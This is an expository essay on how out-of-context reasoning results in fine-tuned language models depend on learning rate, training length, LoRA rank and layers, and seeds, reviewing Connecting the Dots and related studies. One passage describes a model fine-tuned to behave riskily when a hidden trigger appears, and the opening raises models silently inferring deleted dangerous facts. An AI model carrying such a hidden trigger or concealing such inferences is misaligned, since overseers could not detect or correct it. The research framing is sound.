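# How out-of-context reasoning results depend on learning rate, training length, fine-tuning method and random seed

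## What an out-of-context reasoning experiment measures and which settings it fixes

Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) occurs when a large language model draws a conclusion from its training data and uses it, without having the evidence in the prompt or writing out any reasoning. For example, if a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and answers "Camilo José Cela" with no intermediate steps, it has presumably combined two facts that it learned separately. The example comes from Evans's primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026), which notes that other definitions exist. Evans assumes that the model combines the facts in the forward pass, the computation that produces the next word of the answer. In some other cases, where a model infers a pattern from many training examples, part of the reasoning could be said to happen during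 training.

Researchers usually study OOCR by fine-tuning a model on a narrow dataset they have made, then asking it questions of a different kind. The work is partly motivated by a practical concern. If a developer deletes a dangerous fact from the training data, the remaining data may contain enough hints for the model to infer it, and nobody reading the model's output would see the inference happen. But the result of an experiment can depend on how the researchers fine-tuned the model, which makes it harder to establish whether a model is capable of OOCR.

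In the deductive form of OOCR, the training documents state facts that the model has to use or combine. In a schematic example from Evans's slides for a 2023 talk, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, one training document contains "A implies B", another contains "A", and the prompt contains only the question of whether B is true.

In the inductive form, no training document states the conclusion. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on distances and compass directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One document gives its distance from Santiago as 11,800 kilometres. That distance alone places the city only somewhere on a circle around Santiago. Three exact distances would identify it, but the researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometres, so a good estimate needs more. They then asked the model which city it was.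 The answer, Paris, is the latent, meaning the hidden value that the training documents jointly imply.

Treutlein and colleagues define the inductive case formally. One function of a latent *z* generates the training documents *D*, and another generates the test questions *Q*. The questions differ in form from the documents, no document appears in the prompt, and the model can do well on *Q* only if it has learned *z* from *D*.

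Some experiments fit neither form neatly. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) taught GPT-4o that an invented chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, then showed it German replies and asked for the chatbot's name. The model had to reason backwards from the behaviour to the fact that would explain it. It did this for Pangolin, but not reliably for two other invented chatbots.

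### Two scores

Every out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) experiment yields two scores. The training-task score measures the model's performance on held-out examples of the task it was trained on, such as predicting the distance from City 50337 to a city missing from the training set. The OOCR score measures its performance on a different kind of question, which it can answer only by using the latent or the learned fact. Such questions might ask which city City 50337 stands for, what country it is in, or what people eat there.

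An OOCR score means little without a baseline. The original model before fine-tuning is too easy a baseline to beat, because it often refuses to answer questions about a city whose code name it has not seen in training. For free-form questions, Treutlein and colleagues therefore measured how often the fine-tuned model gives one prompt's correct answer in response to a different prompt. If a model says "Paris" for every code name, its score on City 50337, which stands for Paris, is no higher than this baseline.

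A model can be perfect on the training task and no better than baseline on the OOCR questions, because the training task does not require it to connect the code name City 50337 with anything it knows about Paris. The model could learn roughly how far City 50337 lies from each region of the world and estimate the distance to a new city from the distances to cities near it, which would also work well on held-out cities. Training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training answers, and the loss can be equally low whether or not the model makes the connection.

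A model can learn its training task well and still score poorly on out-of-context reasoning (OOCR). In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to play safe otherwise. Its accuracy on new examples of that task was about 1.0, but it did worse than the original model when asked whether it had such a trigger. In one task from Treutlein and colleagues, GPT-3.5 learned the training distribution almost perfectly but scored poorly, though above baseline, when asked about the functions behind the data. On three of their tasks, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were equally good at the training task, but GPT-4 had the higher OOCR score.

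The same gap is larger in the deductive form. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts until they recalled each one perfectly. When a question required two of the facts and the model could not write out its reasoning, accuracy stayed at chance.

A researcher therefore cannot choose the settings of an OOCR experiment by looking at the training loss, the usual method. The largest test of this is *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026), which studies a related kind of generalisation. Yang and Park trained 278 small models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, then fine-tuned each to compute angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the test mixed the two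 groups. Accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. On examples of the kind used in fine-tuning, the median model reached 0.89, and models that never generalised did as well as those that did. Accuracy on these examples gives some indication of generalisation, correlating with mixed-test accuracy at 0.51 across all 278 models, but most models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. Pretraining loss was no better a guide. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 that generalised well, about what a random draw would give.

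### What the researcher has to fix

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights the opposite way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g(θₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Rate Matters* that too large a rate makes the step overshoot and training unstable, while too small a rate makes the weights converge slowly or stay stuck in a poor solution. In classical theory the best rate is inversely proportional to the sharpest curvature of the loss, which depends on the model, the data and the fine-tuning method. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a rate from an earlier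 paper to suit a new experiment.

The batch size is the number of examples per step, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The city dataset of Treutlein and colleagues has 25,225 documents, so one epoch takes 789 steps with batches of 32 and about half as many with batches of 64. The number of steps matters because training longer can partly substitute for a higher learning rate, and vice versa. Under Adam, a common rule for computing the update, each weight moves by roughly η per step, as the AI company Thinking Machines notes in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). The number of steps times η is therefore a rough upper limit on how far a weight can move. Two experiments that both ran for "one epoch at 10⁻⁴" may have very different limits if their datasets or batch sizes differ. The limit also depends on how the learning rate changes during training. Wang and colleagues used a linear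 schedule after 20 warm-up steps, while Thinking Machines held the rate constant. A rate that falls linearly to zero allows about half the total movement of the same rate held constant.

Then there is the question of which weights to move. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method, which replaces a weight matrix W₀ by

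W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B is *d* by *r* and A is *r* by *k*, where the rank *r* is much smaller than either dimension. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 64 trains about 524,000. The addition can change the layer's output in at most *r* independent directions. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is initially zero and does not change the model's output.

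LoRA multiplies its addition to the weights by α/*r*, where α is a constant and *r* is the rank. Hu and colleagues report that, under Adam and with suitable initialisation, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, so a LoRA learning rate published without α leaves part of the step size unstated. Wang and colleagues used α = 32 at rank 64, which gives a factor of one half; at rank 8 the same α would give a factor of 4. Dividing by *r* keeps the best learning rate almost constant as the rank changes, and Thinking Machines found that the best rate shifts by less than a factor of 2 between rank 4 and rank 512. Their best rate for LoRA was about ten times their best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at one shared learning rate is likely to be unfair to at least one of them.

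A steering vector is an even smaller intervention. The researcher leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector *v* at a chosen layer to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading a prompt, so *h* becomes *h* + *v*. Gradient descent can find *v*, as it does A and B. Wang and colleagues trained such vectors for their OOCR tasks and often got the same generalisation as with LoRA.

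A setting is one combination of learning rate, batch size, training length and fine-tuning method. For LoRA, the method includes the rank, α and the layers LoRA adapts.

### What a seed controls

Training involves chance, so two runs at the same setting still give different results. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and the same seed on the same software should reproduce the same random choices. Depending on the study, the seed may fix the order of the data, the starting values in the LoRA matrix A, or the sampling of the dataset. Full fine-tuning has no A to initialise, so a seed that doesn't affect the sampling of the dataset controls fewer random choices there.

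The word "seed" can therefore cover many sources of randomness or only a few. In the vision-language experiments of *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the initial weights and the dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) but did not affect how the data was shuffled. All three runs in each group saw the same batches in the same order, so the published spread leaves out any variation that a different order would have added. That omission could be serious for OOCR. An experiment in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied data order and initial weights separately and found that each changed behaviour on unfamiliar inputs by about the same amount, without affecting accuracy on the practised task.

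Treutlein and colleagues instead used new code names, comparison cities and phrasings in each run on the city task. Their error bars therefore cover more sources of variation, but don't separate the effects of each source. Yang and Park's seeds apply to pretraining, the long first phase of training that produces the model. Someone who fine-tunes a published model usually has the result of only one pretraining seed and cannot repeat pretraining with another.

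### Three kinds of sensitivity

"The result depends on the settings" can mean that changing the settings makes the effect larger or smaller, makes it appear or disappear, or reverses a comparison between two models or methods.

In subliminal learning, a close relative of OOCR, the LoRA rank can change how strong the effect is or whether a study finds it at all. A "teacher" model with a system prompt telling it to love wolves writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained only on those numbers starts to name the wolf as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the student's answers mention wolves at different LoRA ranks. The figure was 8.9% before training, 20.8% at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32, so studies at ranks 8 and 32 would both find the effect and disagree only about its strength. At rank 4 it was 9.1%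 and at rank 512 it was 10.3%, so a study at either of those ranks would find almost no effect. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning.

Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) can also depend on which layers LoRA trains. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to every layer of Gemma, the model's OOCR score was negligible on both the city task and a task about hidden arithmetic functions. When they applied it to a single well-chosen layer, the score was high on the functions task and more than negligible on the city task.

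The best evidence on how learning rate affects the ranking of fine-tuning methods comes from ordinary fine-tuning on tasks such as mathematics and code. Lee and colleagues compared standard LoRA with nine proposed improvements and found that the methods had different best learning rates, ten times apart in one case. When each method used its own best rate, their peak scores were within 1 to 2% of each other. Lee and colleagues also checked 64 earlier papers and found that 46 had used a fixed learning rate. In the sweep in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a variant called LoRA-GA beat standard LoRA on school mathematics by 64.06 to 52.82 at a rate of 10⁻⁶, but lost this advantage at better rates. OOCR scores may not behave just like mathematics scores, but if two methods have different best rates, a comparison at one rate partly measures which method that rate suits.

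### The working range

The working range of a setting is the interval within which the OOCR score clearly exceeds its baseline. For learning rates, a logarithmic scale makes sense because the ratio between two rates matters, not the difference. If OOCR appears between η₁ and η₂, the width of the range in factors of ten is log₁₀(η₂/η₁). For example, a range from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ has width 1.

The narrower the range of learning rates that produces OOCR, the finer the search has to be. Suppose the range spans 0.5 orders of magnitude and a researcher tries rates a factor of ten apart. If the researcher doesn't know where the range lies, the chance that every rate misses it is one half. The eight rates in the LoRA sweep just mentioned run from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. If they were evenly spaced on a log scale, they would be about 0.43 orders of magnitude apart, so at least one would fall inside any range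 spanning 0.5 orders of magnitude between those limits.

To interpret the width of the OOCR range, a researcher also needs to know the range of learning rates at which the model learns the training task, because every fine-tuned ability fails when the rate is so low that the model learns nothing or so high that training breaks down. If the two ranges coincide, OOCR is no more sensitive to the learning rate than the training task is, and a poor training-task score will warn the researcher that something is wrong. If the OOCR range is much narrower and lies inside the training range, OOCR can fail without that warning. Suppose the model learns the distances well over a range of width 2 on the logarithmic scale, but can name the city over a range of width 0.5. Then three quarters of the rates that look fine on the training task, counted on that scale, give a null result. The training range also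 helps in comparing methods. If LoRA needs ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning for everything, its OOCR range will also be ten times higher, and that difference would not show which method is better at producing OOCR.

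## The settings behind the first results on inferring latent variables

Treutlein and colleagues introduced inductive OOCR in *Connecting the Dots*, presented at NeurIPS in December 2024. They built five tasks, including the city task, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on all five and the more capable GPT-4 on four. On every task, the models beat the baseline on the OOCR questions overall, though sometimes only slightly. This is good evidence that inductive OOCR happens. However, the researchers published only one setting per task for these models, so the study provides almost no evidence about how carefully a researcher has to choose the settings to produce it.

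### The five tasks

In the Locations task, code names stand for five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training documents compare each of them with 500 known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model can't identify a city from its neighbours. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 estimated distances to new distant cities with an average error of 283 kilometres. When asked which city a code name stood for, without being given options, it answered correctly 56% of the time. Another question tested whether it could use this knowledge by asking for a common local food and offering five options, with the wrong ones coming from neighbouring countries. GPT-3.5 gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

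All five cities are famous, and the 56% result probably depends on their fame. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even when the researchers supplied distances to nearby Turkish cities. The model could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

In Coins, each training document shows the result of one coin flip as the output of a few lines of Python code. Two of the four coins are fair, one favours heads and one favours tails. The favoured side comes up with probability 0.7 in half of the runs and 0.8 in the other half. A single flip gives almost no information about which probability applies, and even an ideal statistician would need 122 flips to tell the two apart with 90% reliability. When asked to choose between 0.7 and 0.8, every model leaned towards 0.8. But models trained on 0.8 leaned further, and the researchers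 could use this difference to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on questions about which side a biased coin favours, but could not tell biased coins from fair ones.

The Functions task uses 19 simple functions, such as x + 14 and x mod 2 (the remainder after division by 2). Each has a meaningless six-letter name, and a typical training document shows the output for one input. After training GPT-3.5 on these documents, the researchers asked it to define a function in Python or find an input that would produce a given output. It could define most of the simple functions but struggled with those that multiply and then add. Combining two functions was too hard without further training, so the researchers trained the model on examples of this for eight of the functions and tested it on the rest. It beat the baseline by 6% when feeding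 one function's output into another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting two outputs.

In these three tasks, the model can attach the latent to a name, but Mixture of Functions has no names. For each run, the researchers picked two functions out of five, and each document shows three input-output pairs from one of the two. After training, they asked the model to pick out both functions from a list of all five. GPT-3.5 mastered the training task but scored poorly on this question. It did so even with a prompt in the training format, with the answers blanked out, which the researchers inserted before each question because it improved results.

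In Parity Learning, eight named variables each equal 0 or 1, and each document shows whether the sum of four, five or six of them is odd or even. The five-term sums are essential because if every sum had an even number of terms, swapping all the 0s and 1s would leave every answer unchanged, and the data would not determine the values. When the researchers asked for a variable's value directly, GPT-3.5 assigned the correct value a probability of about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

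Every training answer in the parity task was 0 or 1, and on less direct questions about parity the fine-tuned models often replied with a number when the question called for "True" or "False". For four kinds of question, the researchers put worked examples with other variables in the prompt, which helped the models recover their old abilities. So a model can learn a latent and still get a low OOCR score, because fine-tuning has damaged its ability to answer questions unlike the training task. More training might then strengthen the model's knowledge of the latent while weakening its ability to express it. If so, the OOCR score could peak well before the training-task score does.

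To find out whether fine-tuning was necessary, the researchers also put up to 200 training documents in the prompt of the original GPT-3.5. This worked worse than fine-tuning on every task, and essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity. The comparison favors the fine-tuned models, which saw thousands of relevant documents, and the researchers did not try to optimize the prompts. But going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference. The researchers infer that the fine-tuned models probably learn the latent during fine-tuning, rather than recalling training examples and working it out when asked a question. This is a good reason to examine how the models were fine-tuned.

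### The published settings

The table gives the settings for the GPT models. The step counts follow from the number of documents, the batch size and the number of epochs.

| Task | Learning-rate multiplier | Batch size | Epochs | Documents | Steps | GPT-3.5 runs | GPT-4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 10 | 32 | 1 | 25,225 | 789 | 10 | 5 |
| Coins | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 24 | 8 |
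| Functions | 8 | 64 | 1 | 96,000 | 1,500 | 10 | none |
| Mixture of Functions | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 10 |
| Parity Learning | 10 | 64 | 1 | 32,000 | 500 | 10 | 5 |

The first column of numbers lists learning-rate multipliers rather than learning rates. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning API, which trains a model on OpenAI's computers and lets the customer choose a few settings. The API applies the customer's multiplier to a base rate that OpenAI does not disclose. A multiplier of 10 means a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ if the base rate is 10⁻⁵, but 2 × 10⁻⁵ if the base rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶. Someone repeating Locations on an open model can copy the batch size and the number of epochs but has to guess the learning rate.

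The table describes only part of each setting, and the learning rate is only one of the unknowns. The researchers list as a limitation that they had no access to the models' architecture, original training data or fine-tuning algorithm. They could not check whether the service updates all the weights or uses LoRA, and if it uses LoRA, they did not know the rank, α or layers. This is a serious gap, because when Wang and colleagues varied the layers on an open model, OOCR appeared with some choices and not with others.

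In the Coins task, a model that has learned the flips as well as possible should give heads a probability of 0.8 if the coin lands heads 80% of the time, but every model gave more than 0.9. The researchers suggest two possible causes. One is the earlier training from human feedback that turned GPT into a chat assistant, which can make a model's probabilities too extreme. The other is an undisclosed feature of OpenAI's service that helps in typical cases but has this side effect. The learning rate or the number of epochs could also be responsible, which one could test by varying them on an open model.

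The excess also makes the OOCR score harder to interpret. For coins with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the models had learned roughly 0.82 and 0.97. An answer of 0.97 for the second coin accurately reflects what the model learned, but the researchers' scoring counts it as wrong. They therefore rescored the answers, treating the learned probabilities as correct. On the question about a coin's exact probability, this lowered GPT-3.5's score and raised GPT-4's, so the result was inconclusive.

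There is one pattern in the table that may mean something. If OpenAI's service uses Adam, with the same base rate and schedule throughout, steps times learning rate gives these rough limits on how far a weight can move, in units of the base rate:

- 3,000 for Mixture of Functions
- 5,000 for Parity Learning
- 6,000 for Coins
- 7,890 for Locations
- 12,000 for Functions

These limits differ only by a factor of four, although the multipliers differ by a factor of ten. Parity Learning has a tenth of the steps of Coins, or slightly less, and ten times the multiplier. Perhaps the researchers found by trial and error that OOCR needs a certain total amount of training, and used high multipliers to make up for short runs. With only five data points, though, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

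### What one setting per task can establish

The researchers chose the settings after preliminary experiments on GPT-3.5. They do not report which values they tried, how the models scored at the values they rejected, or whether they were trying to maximise the training-task score or the OOCR score.

The researchers wanted to know whether language models are capable of inductive OOCR at all. They looked for a setting that works, but that hardly matters for this question. If a model clearly beats the baseline at one setting, the answer is yes, however many other settings would have failed.

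Results at a single learning rate multiplier cannot show how wide a range of multipliers would work. GPT-3.5 names the right city 56% of the time at a multiplier of 10. At 5 or 20 it might do just as well, or it might fall to the baseline, and everything in the paper is compatible with both. The table adds up to 102 fine-tuned models, which is a lot for this kind of work, but another hundred at the same settings would only give a more precise average at those settings.

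Comparing the rows of the table is not a substitute for a sweep either. Mixture of Functions has a multiplier of 2 and a poor score, while Locations has a multiplier of 10 and a respectable one, but the two tasks also differ in difficulty, batch size, number of documents and GPT-3.5 version. The researchers used three versions, partly because OpenAI limited how many times a customer could fine-tune each one.

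The researchers could have run a sweep without knowing the secret base rate, because the width of the working range depends only on a ratio of two rates, and the base rate cancels out. For example, if they had tried multipliers of 1, 3, 10 and 30 on Locations and found OOCR only at 3 and 10, they could have said that the range is at least half an order of magnitude wide and less than one and a half. Cost was more likely the obstacle, since they already ran fewer models on GPT-4 to save money, and four multipliers with ten runs each would have taken 40 models for one task.

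The researchers also adjusted things that are not in the table. They wrote the training documents for four of the tasks as Python code because this had worked better in preliminary experiments. They tried many wordings of the question about a coin's exact probability and kept one that seemed to do slightly better than the others. They hid famous cities because obscure ones didn't work. They disclose these choices and describe OOCR performance as potentially "both high variance and sensitive to prompts". A replication can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the learning rate. Someone who uses the published multiplier with different wording, or with less famous cities, and gets nothing can't tell from the original scores which change was responsible.

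### Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4

GPT-4 had a higher average OOCR score than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. (One sentence in an appendix gives the opposite result, but it contradicts the main text and looks like a mistake.) Both models trained on the same data with the same multiplier, batch size and number of epochs. The researchers had chosen these values using GPT-3.5 alone.

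GPT-4 did better than the other model even though the settings were tuned for the other model, which would normally favour that model. This makes the ranking of the two models more believable than if the researchers had tuned the settings only for GPT-4. It also suggests that the measured gap may be too small, since GPT-4 might have done better still with its own settings.

This argument assumes that the preliminary experiments found a near-optimal setting for GPT-3.5, which may be false. Suppose GPT-3.5 does best on some task at a multiplier of 4 and GPT-4 at 10, and the researchers tried only 1 and 10. They would have picked 10 for GPT-3.5 as the better of two poor choices, and by luck given GPT-4 its ideal setting. OpenAI may also use different base learning rates for the two models, in which case the same multiplier produces different learning rates.

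The training-task scores don't settle why GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 at OOCR. On Locations, GPT-4 was also better at the training task, with an error of about 180 kilometres compared with about 280 for GPT-3.5, so its higher OOCR score may partly reflect more accurate learning of the distances. On the other three tasks, the two models did equally well in training, so the researchers rightly conclude that better learning of the training task can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4's advantage. But GPT-3.5 may still have been at a poor setting for OOCR, and its training-task score would not show this.

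Some of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 may have nothing to do with inferring latents. In one of the Coins questions, the model has to choose how much to bet on heads, which requires reasoning about betting as well as inferring which side the coin favours. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on whether a coin is biased, and very well on the indirect questions generally, but no better on whether the probability was 0.7 or 0.8. The researchers attribute part of the difference to GPT-4's better general reasoning.

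They conclude that inductive OOCR may improve with scale, but that being confident would require more careful experiments, because the two models may also differ in architecture and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them. One could add that a fair comparison needs a separate search for good settings on each model.

### Two similar functions with very different scores

For most tasks, the researchers published averages and a 90% confidence interval over runs. An average of 56% on Locations could arise in several ways. Half of the runs might work almost perfectly while the other half fail, which would make the interval wide. Every run might instead usually get the same three cities right and the other two wrong. The interval would then be narrow, and readers couldn't tell from it that the model always fails on a particular city, such as Lagos.

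For Functions, the researchers also published a score for each function, and the scores varied widely. GPT-3.5 was right about 65% of the time when asked to define x − 1 in Python, but showed no sign of OOCR when asked to define x + 5. The two functions are very similar. For both, the model saw only inputs and outputs, without the extra training on combinations, so that training can't explain the difference.

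GPT-3.5 often defined x + 5 as x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so the researchers suggest that it may have learned that the function adds a small number without being able to say which. They don't know why this would affect x + 5 but not x − 1. They mention the model's earlier training, the way it splits text into pieces and the influence of the other functions as possible causes. When a function's random name began with "py", the model sometimes replied with the kind of text that Python prints to identify a function in memory, instead of a definition. The researchers also warn that scores for single functions are noisy, so other runs or small changes to the experiment might give different results.

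Bad luck with names or seeds seems an unlikely explanation for a complete failure. The researchers drew new names and new training data for each of the ten runs, so an unfortunate name should have spoiled only one or two. All ten runs shared the same model, setting and list of functions. A slightly different learning rate might have made x + 5 succeed or x − 1 fail, but the researchers did not report runs at other rates, so there is no way to tell.

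In a second version of the task, GPT-3.5 learned to define functions such as x + 883, so large constants, at least, are not the problem. The comparison with x + 5 is not quite fair, though, because GPT-3.5 had received the extra training on combinations for x + 883.

A study with a single latent would have missed this variation. Researchers who tested only x + 5 would have reported that GPT-3.5 could learn a function but not say what it was, while those who tested only x − 1 in the same runs would have reported that it could do both.

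### The Llama 3 replication

The researchers repeated one of the five tasks, Parity Learning, on an open model, Meta's Llama 3, with ten runs each for the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions. These are the only runs for which the paper gives an actual learning rate. It rose to a peak of 10⁻⁵ over the first 100 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to 10⁻⁶. Training lasted 6,000 steps with batches of 64, or 384,000 examples. The runs used LoRA, but the paper doesn't give the rank, α, or the layers it was applied to.

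Both models beat the baseline. This rules out that inductive OOCR is a product of some hidden feature of OpenAI's service, but only for Parity Learning, where each latent is a single 0 or 1. The Llama runs did not test whether a model can connect a code name with what it already knows about geography, which it has to do to name a city.

Llama received twelve times as many examples as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which trained on 32,000. Llama may need more evidence to find the latents, or the learning rate may explain the difference just as well. At a peak rate of 10⁻⁴, Llama's weights could have moved about as far in 600 steps as in 6,000 steps at 10⁻⁵, and 600 steps is close to the 500 that the GPT models had. The researchers do not report any shorter runs or higher rates for Llama, so it is unclear whether the extra data was necessary.

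Contrary to what the GPT results would suggest, the 8-billion-parameter model did better than the 70-billion one when asked directly for the value of a variable. The larger model did better when it had to insert the value into a piece of text or use it to decide which of two words to print. Both had the same learning rate schedule and number of steps. Perhaps size doesn't help with the direct question, or a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵ may suit the smaller model better and the larger one would have done better than it at another rate.

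Later work has tested open models on tasks other than Parity Learning. Evans, who co-wrote *Connecting the Dots*, lists four works on inductive OOCR in the 2026 primer. They are *Connecting the Dots* itself, two works by Betley and colleagues (2025) that use other latents, such as a preference for risky choices, and a study by Wang and colleagues that ran the Functions and Locations tasks on Gemma 3 12B.

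## Learning rate and length of training

The learning rate can determine whether a model reasons from new facts, even when the model learns the facts equally well at each rate. The clearest evidence comes from a deductive task in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (2024). Feng, Russell and Steinhardt taught OLMo-7B, an open model, where 20 invented people live, using sentences such as "Grace Miller lives in Tokyo", then asked the model what language people speak in Grace Miller's city. To answer, the model has to combine the new fact with what it already knew about Tokyo.

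Each answer's score is its rank among 20 options, so 0 is perfect and guessing gives about 9.5. After eight epochs at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the mean rank was 0.00 on both the facts and the language questions, compared with 9.20 and 9.25 before fine-tuning. At 10⁻⁵ the model seemed to learn the facts just as well, but it did significantly worse at reasoning from them. A researcher who checked only the scores on the facts would have had no reason to prefer either rate.

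### How the rate can change OOCR and leave the training task alone

To answer the language question, the model has to recognise Grace Miller in a prompt worded differently from the training sentences, retrieve Tokyo from the weights that fine-tuning changed, and get from Tokyo to Japanese using knowledge it had before fine-tuning. The training loss is just as low even if fine-tuning damages the link from Tokyo to Japanese or stores the new fact where that link can't use it.

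Feng and colleagues showed that two models can recall a fact equally well but differ greatly in whether they can reason from it, depending on where they store it. When the researchers froze the first 24 of OLMo's 32 layers during fine-tuning, the model still learned every fact, but its mean rank on the language questions was 6.50. When they froze the last eight layers instead, the mean rank was 0.10. A high learning rate might do harm by changing where the model stores facts, but this is conjecture because the experiment did not compare learning rates.

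A second experiment shows more directly that the learning rate can change what a model learns. Feng and colleagues assigned a random animal to each city, such as the tiger to Tokyo. They trained OLMo on sentences with a made-up verb, such as "Grace Miller dax Tokyo", and then on their consequences, such as "Grace Miller wug the tiger". The model can learn these consequences either by learning the general step from a city to its animal or by memorising that Grace Miller goes with the tiger.

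To find out whether the model had learned the general step or memorised the answers, they isolated the change in its weights during the second stage and added it to another copy of the model, which had learned different cities for the same people. The copy should output the animal of Grace Miller's new city if the change contains the general step, and still output "tiger" if it contains a memorised answer. The table gives mean ranks after eight epochs, averaged over five seeds. Lower ranks are better, and the second column shows how well the copy had learned its own facts before the change was added.

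| Learning rate | Facts | Animal of the new city | Memorised animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.00 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.61 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

The copy recalled its facts almost perfectly at three of the four rates, but it tended to favour the inferred animal only at 3 × 10⁻⁶. At both 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ it favoured the memorised one. It isn't clear why the lowest rate favours memorisation. The results at the high rates are also a little hard to interpret, because adding together weight changes from separate training runs is riskier when the changes are larger. After the addition, the copy's mean rank on its own facts was 0.1 at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.7 at 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the addition itself probably caused some of the decline.

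In an inductive task, the model may never learn the latent if the learning rate is too low. With City 50337, it might first learn the typical distances between large cities, then a rough distance for each code name, and training might end before it connects the code name with Paris. This order of learning is a guess. A very low rate would also be noticeable in the training-task score, but a slightly low one might not be.

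Too high a learning rate could do harm in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others. One possibility is that it damages the knowledge that OOCR questions need. A model that has learned that City 50337 is Paris still can't name a local food if fine-tuning has disrupted what it knew about French cooking. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) measured something similar in models trained to write out their reasoning, which can stop doing so after fine-tuning on ordinary data. With one run at each of three rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, the models generally kept valid reasoning for longer at lower rates, but learned the new task less well. An exception was Nemotron-7B, which lost its reasoning on chemistry data about equally fast at every rate. The study supports the idea that a higher rate erodes older abilities faster, but it did not measure OOCR.

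Another possibility is that a high learning rate locks the model into the answer format of the training data. Fine-tuning did this to some extent in the parity task, but nobody varied the learning rate there. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) describes a related failure, in which training on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even though its weights contain the right one. The choice of training facts caused that failure, and it is conjecture that a high learning rate has the same effect.

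A high learning rate may also prevent a model from ever finding a solution that generalises. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compared learning rates in small models trained on synthetic tasks that involve combining facts and drawing analogies. At high rates, the models did not reliably learn to draw analogies and had difficulty even combining facts. At lower rates, they first fitted the training data and generalised afterwards. This effect may not carry over to a large pretrained model, which can already combine many facts before fine-tuning starts.

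These explanations predict different results, so one could test them on an inductive task. If the knowledge is damaged, the fine-tuned model should also fail when the question uses the name Paris instead of the code name. If the format is the problem, the model should do better when the question allows an answer in the training format. If the model fails only on questions with the code name, whatever their format, it probably never connected the code name to Paris.

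### Epochs, steps, documents and tokens

Papers often give the length of training in epochs, which is the least informative measure when datasets differ in size. Two researchers who each train for three epochs at a constant rate of 10⁻⁵ can take very different numbers of gradient steps.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 3 | 3 |
| Distinct documents | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens per document | 100 | 300 |
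| Batch size | 50 | 10 |
| Steps | 60 | 6,000 |
| Total tokens | 300,000 | 18,000,000 |
| Steps × rate | 0.0006 | 0.06 |

Runs A and B both train for three epochs, but B takes 100 times as many steps, so its weights can move up to 100 times as far. If out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) appears only in B, the cause could be the extra steps, the extra documents or the extra text, none of which show up in the number of epochs.

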